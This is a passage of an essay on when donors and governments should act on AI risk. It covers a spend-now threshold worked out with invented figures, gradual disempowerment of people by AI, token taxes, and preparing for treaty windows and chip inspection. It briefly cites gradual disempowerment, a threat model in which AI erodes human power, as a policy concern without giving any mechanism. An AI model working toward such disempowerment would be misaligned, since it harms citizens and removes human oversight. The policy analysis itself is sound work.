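With these invented figures, the donor should spend now if the yearly risk is above about 8.5 percent. Someone who shares MacAskill's doubts that this is the hinge of history would probably put the risk lower, and someone who expects automated research to transform AI by 2030 would put it much higher. The donor can also divide the money between now and later, since the first projects funded are usually the most valuable.

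Gradual disempowerment is a reason to act early even though no date stands out, because people lose the means to resist as it proceeds. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI through its use of tokens, and should pass such laws before they lose their incentive to care for their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, so that people could see the change as it happens. If AI is a normal technology, there is more time. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, which would be useful whenever trouble came.

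People who expect a decisive moment but don't know when it will come can still prepare for it. A policy window for an international agreement may close before anyone can draft the terms and test the inspection equipment, so that work has to be done before the window opens. If the benefit of using the window would be 20 times the expense of staying ready for a year, preparing is worthwhile as long as the window has more than a 5 percent chance of opening each year. The preparations must be updated as the technology changes, since inspection equipment designed for the chips of 2026 may not work on those of 2032.
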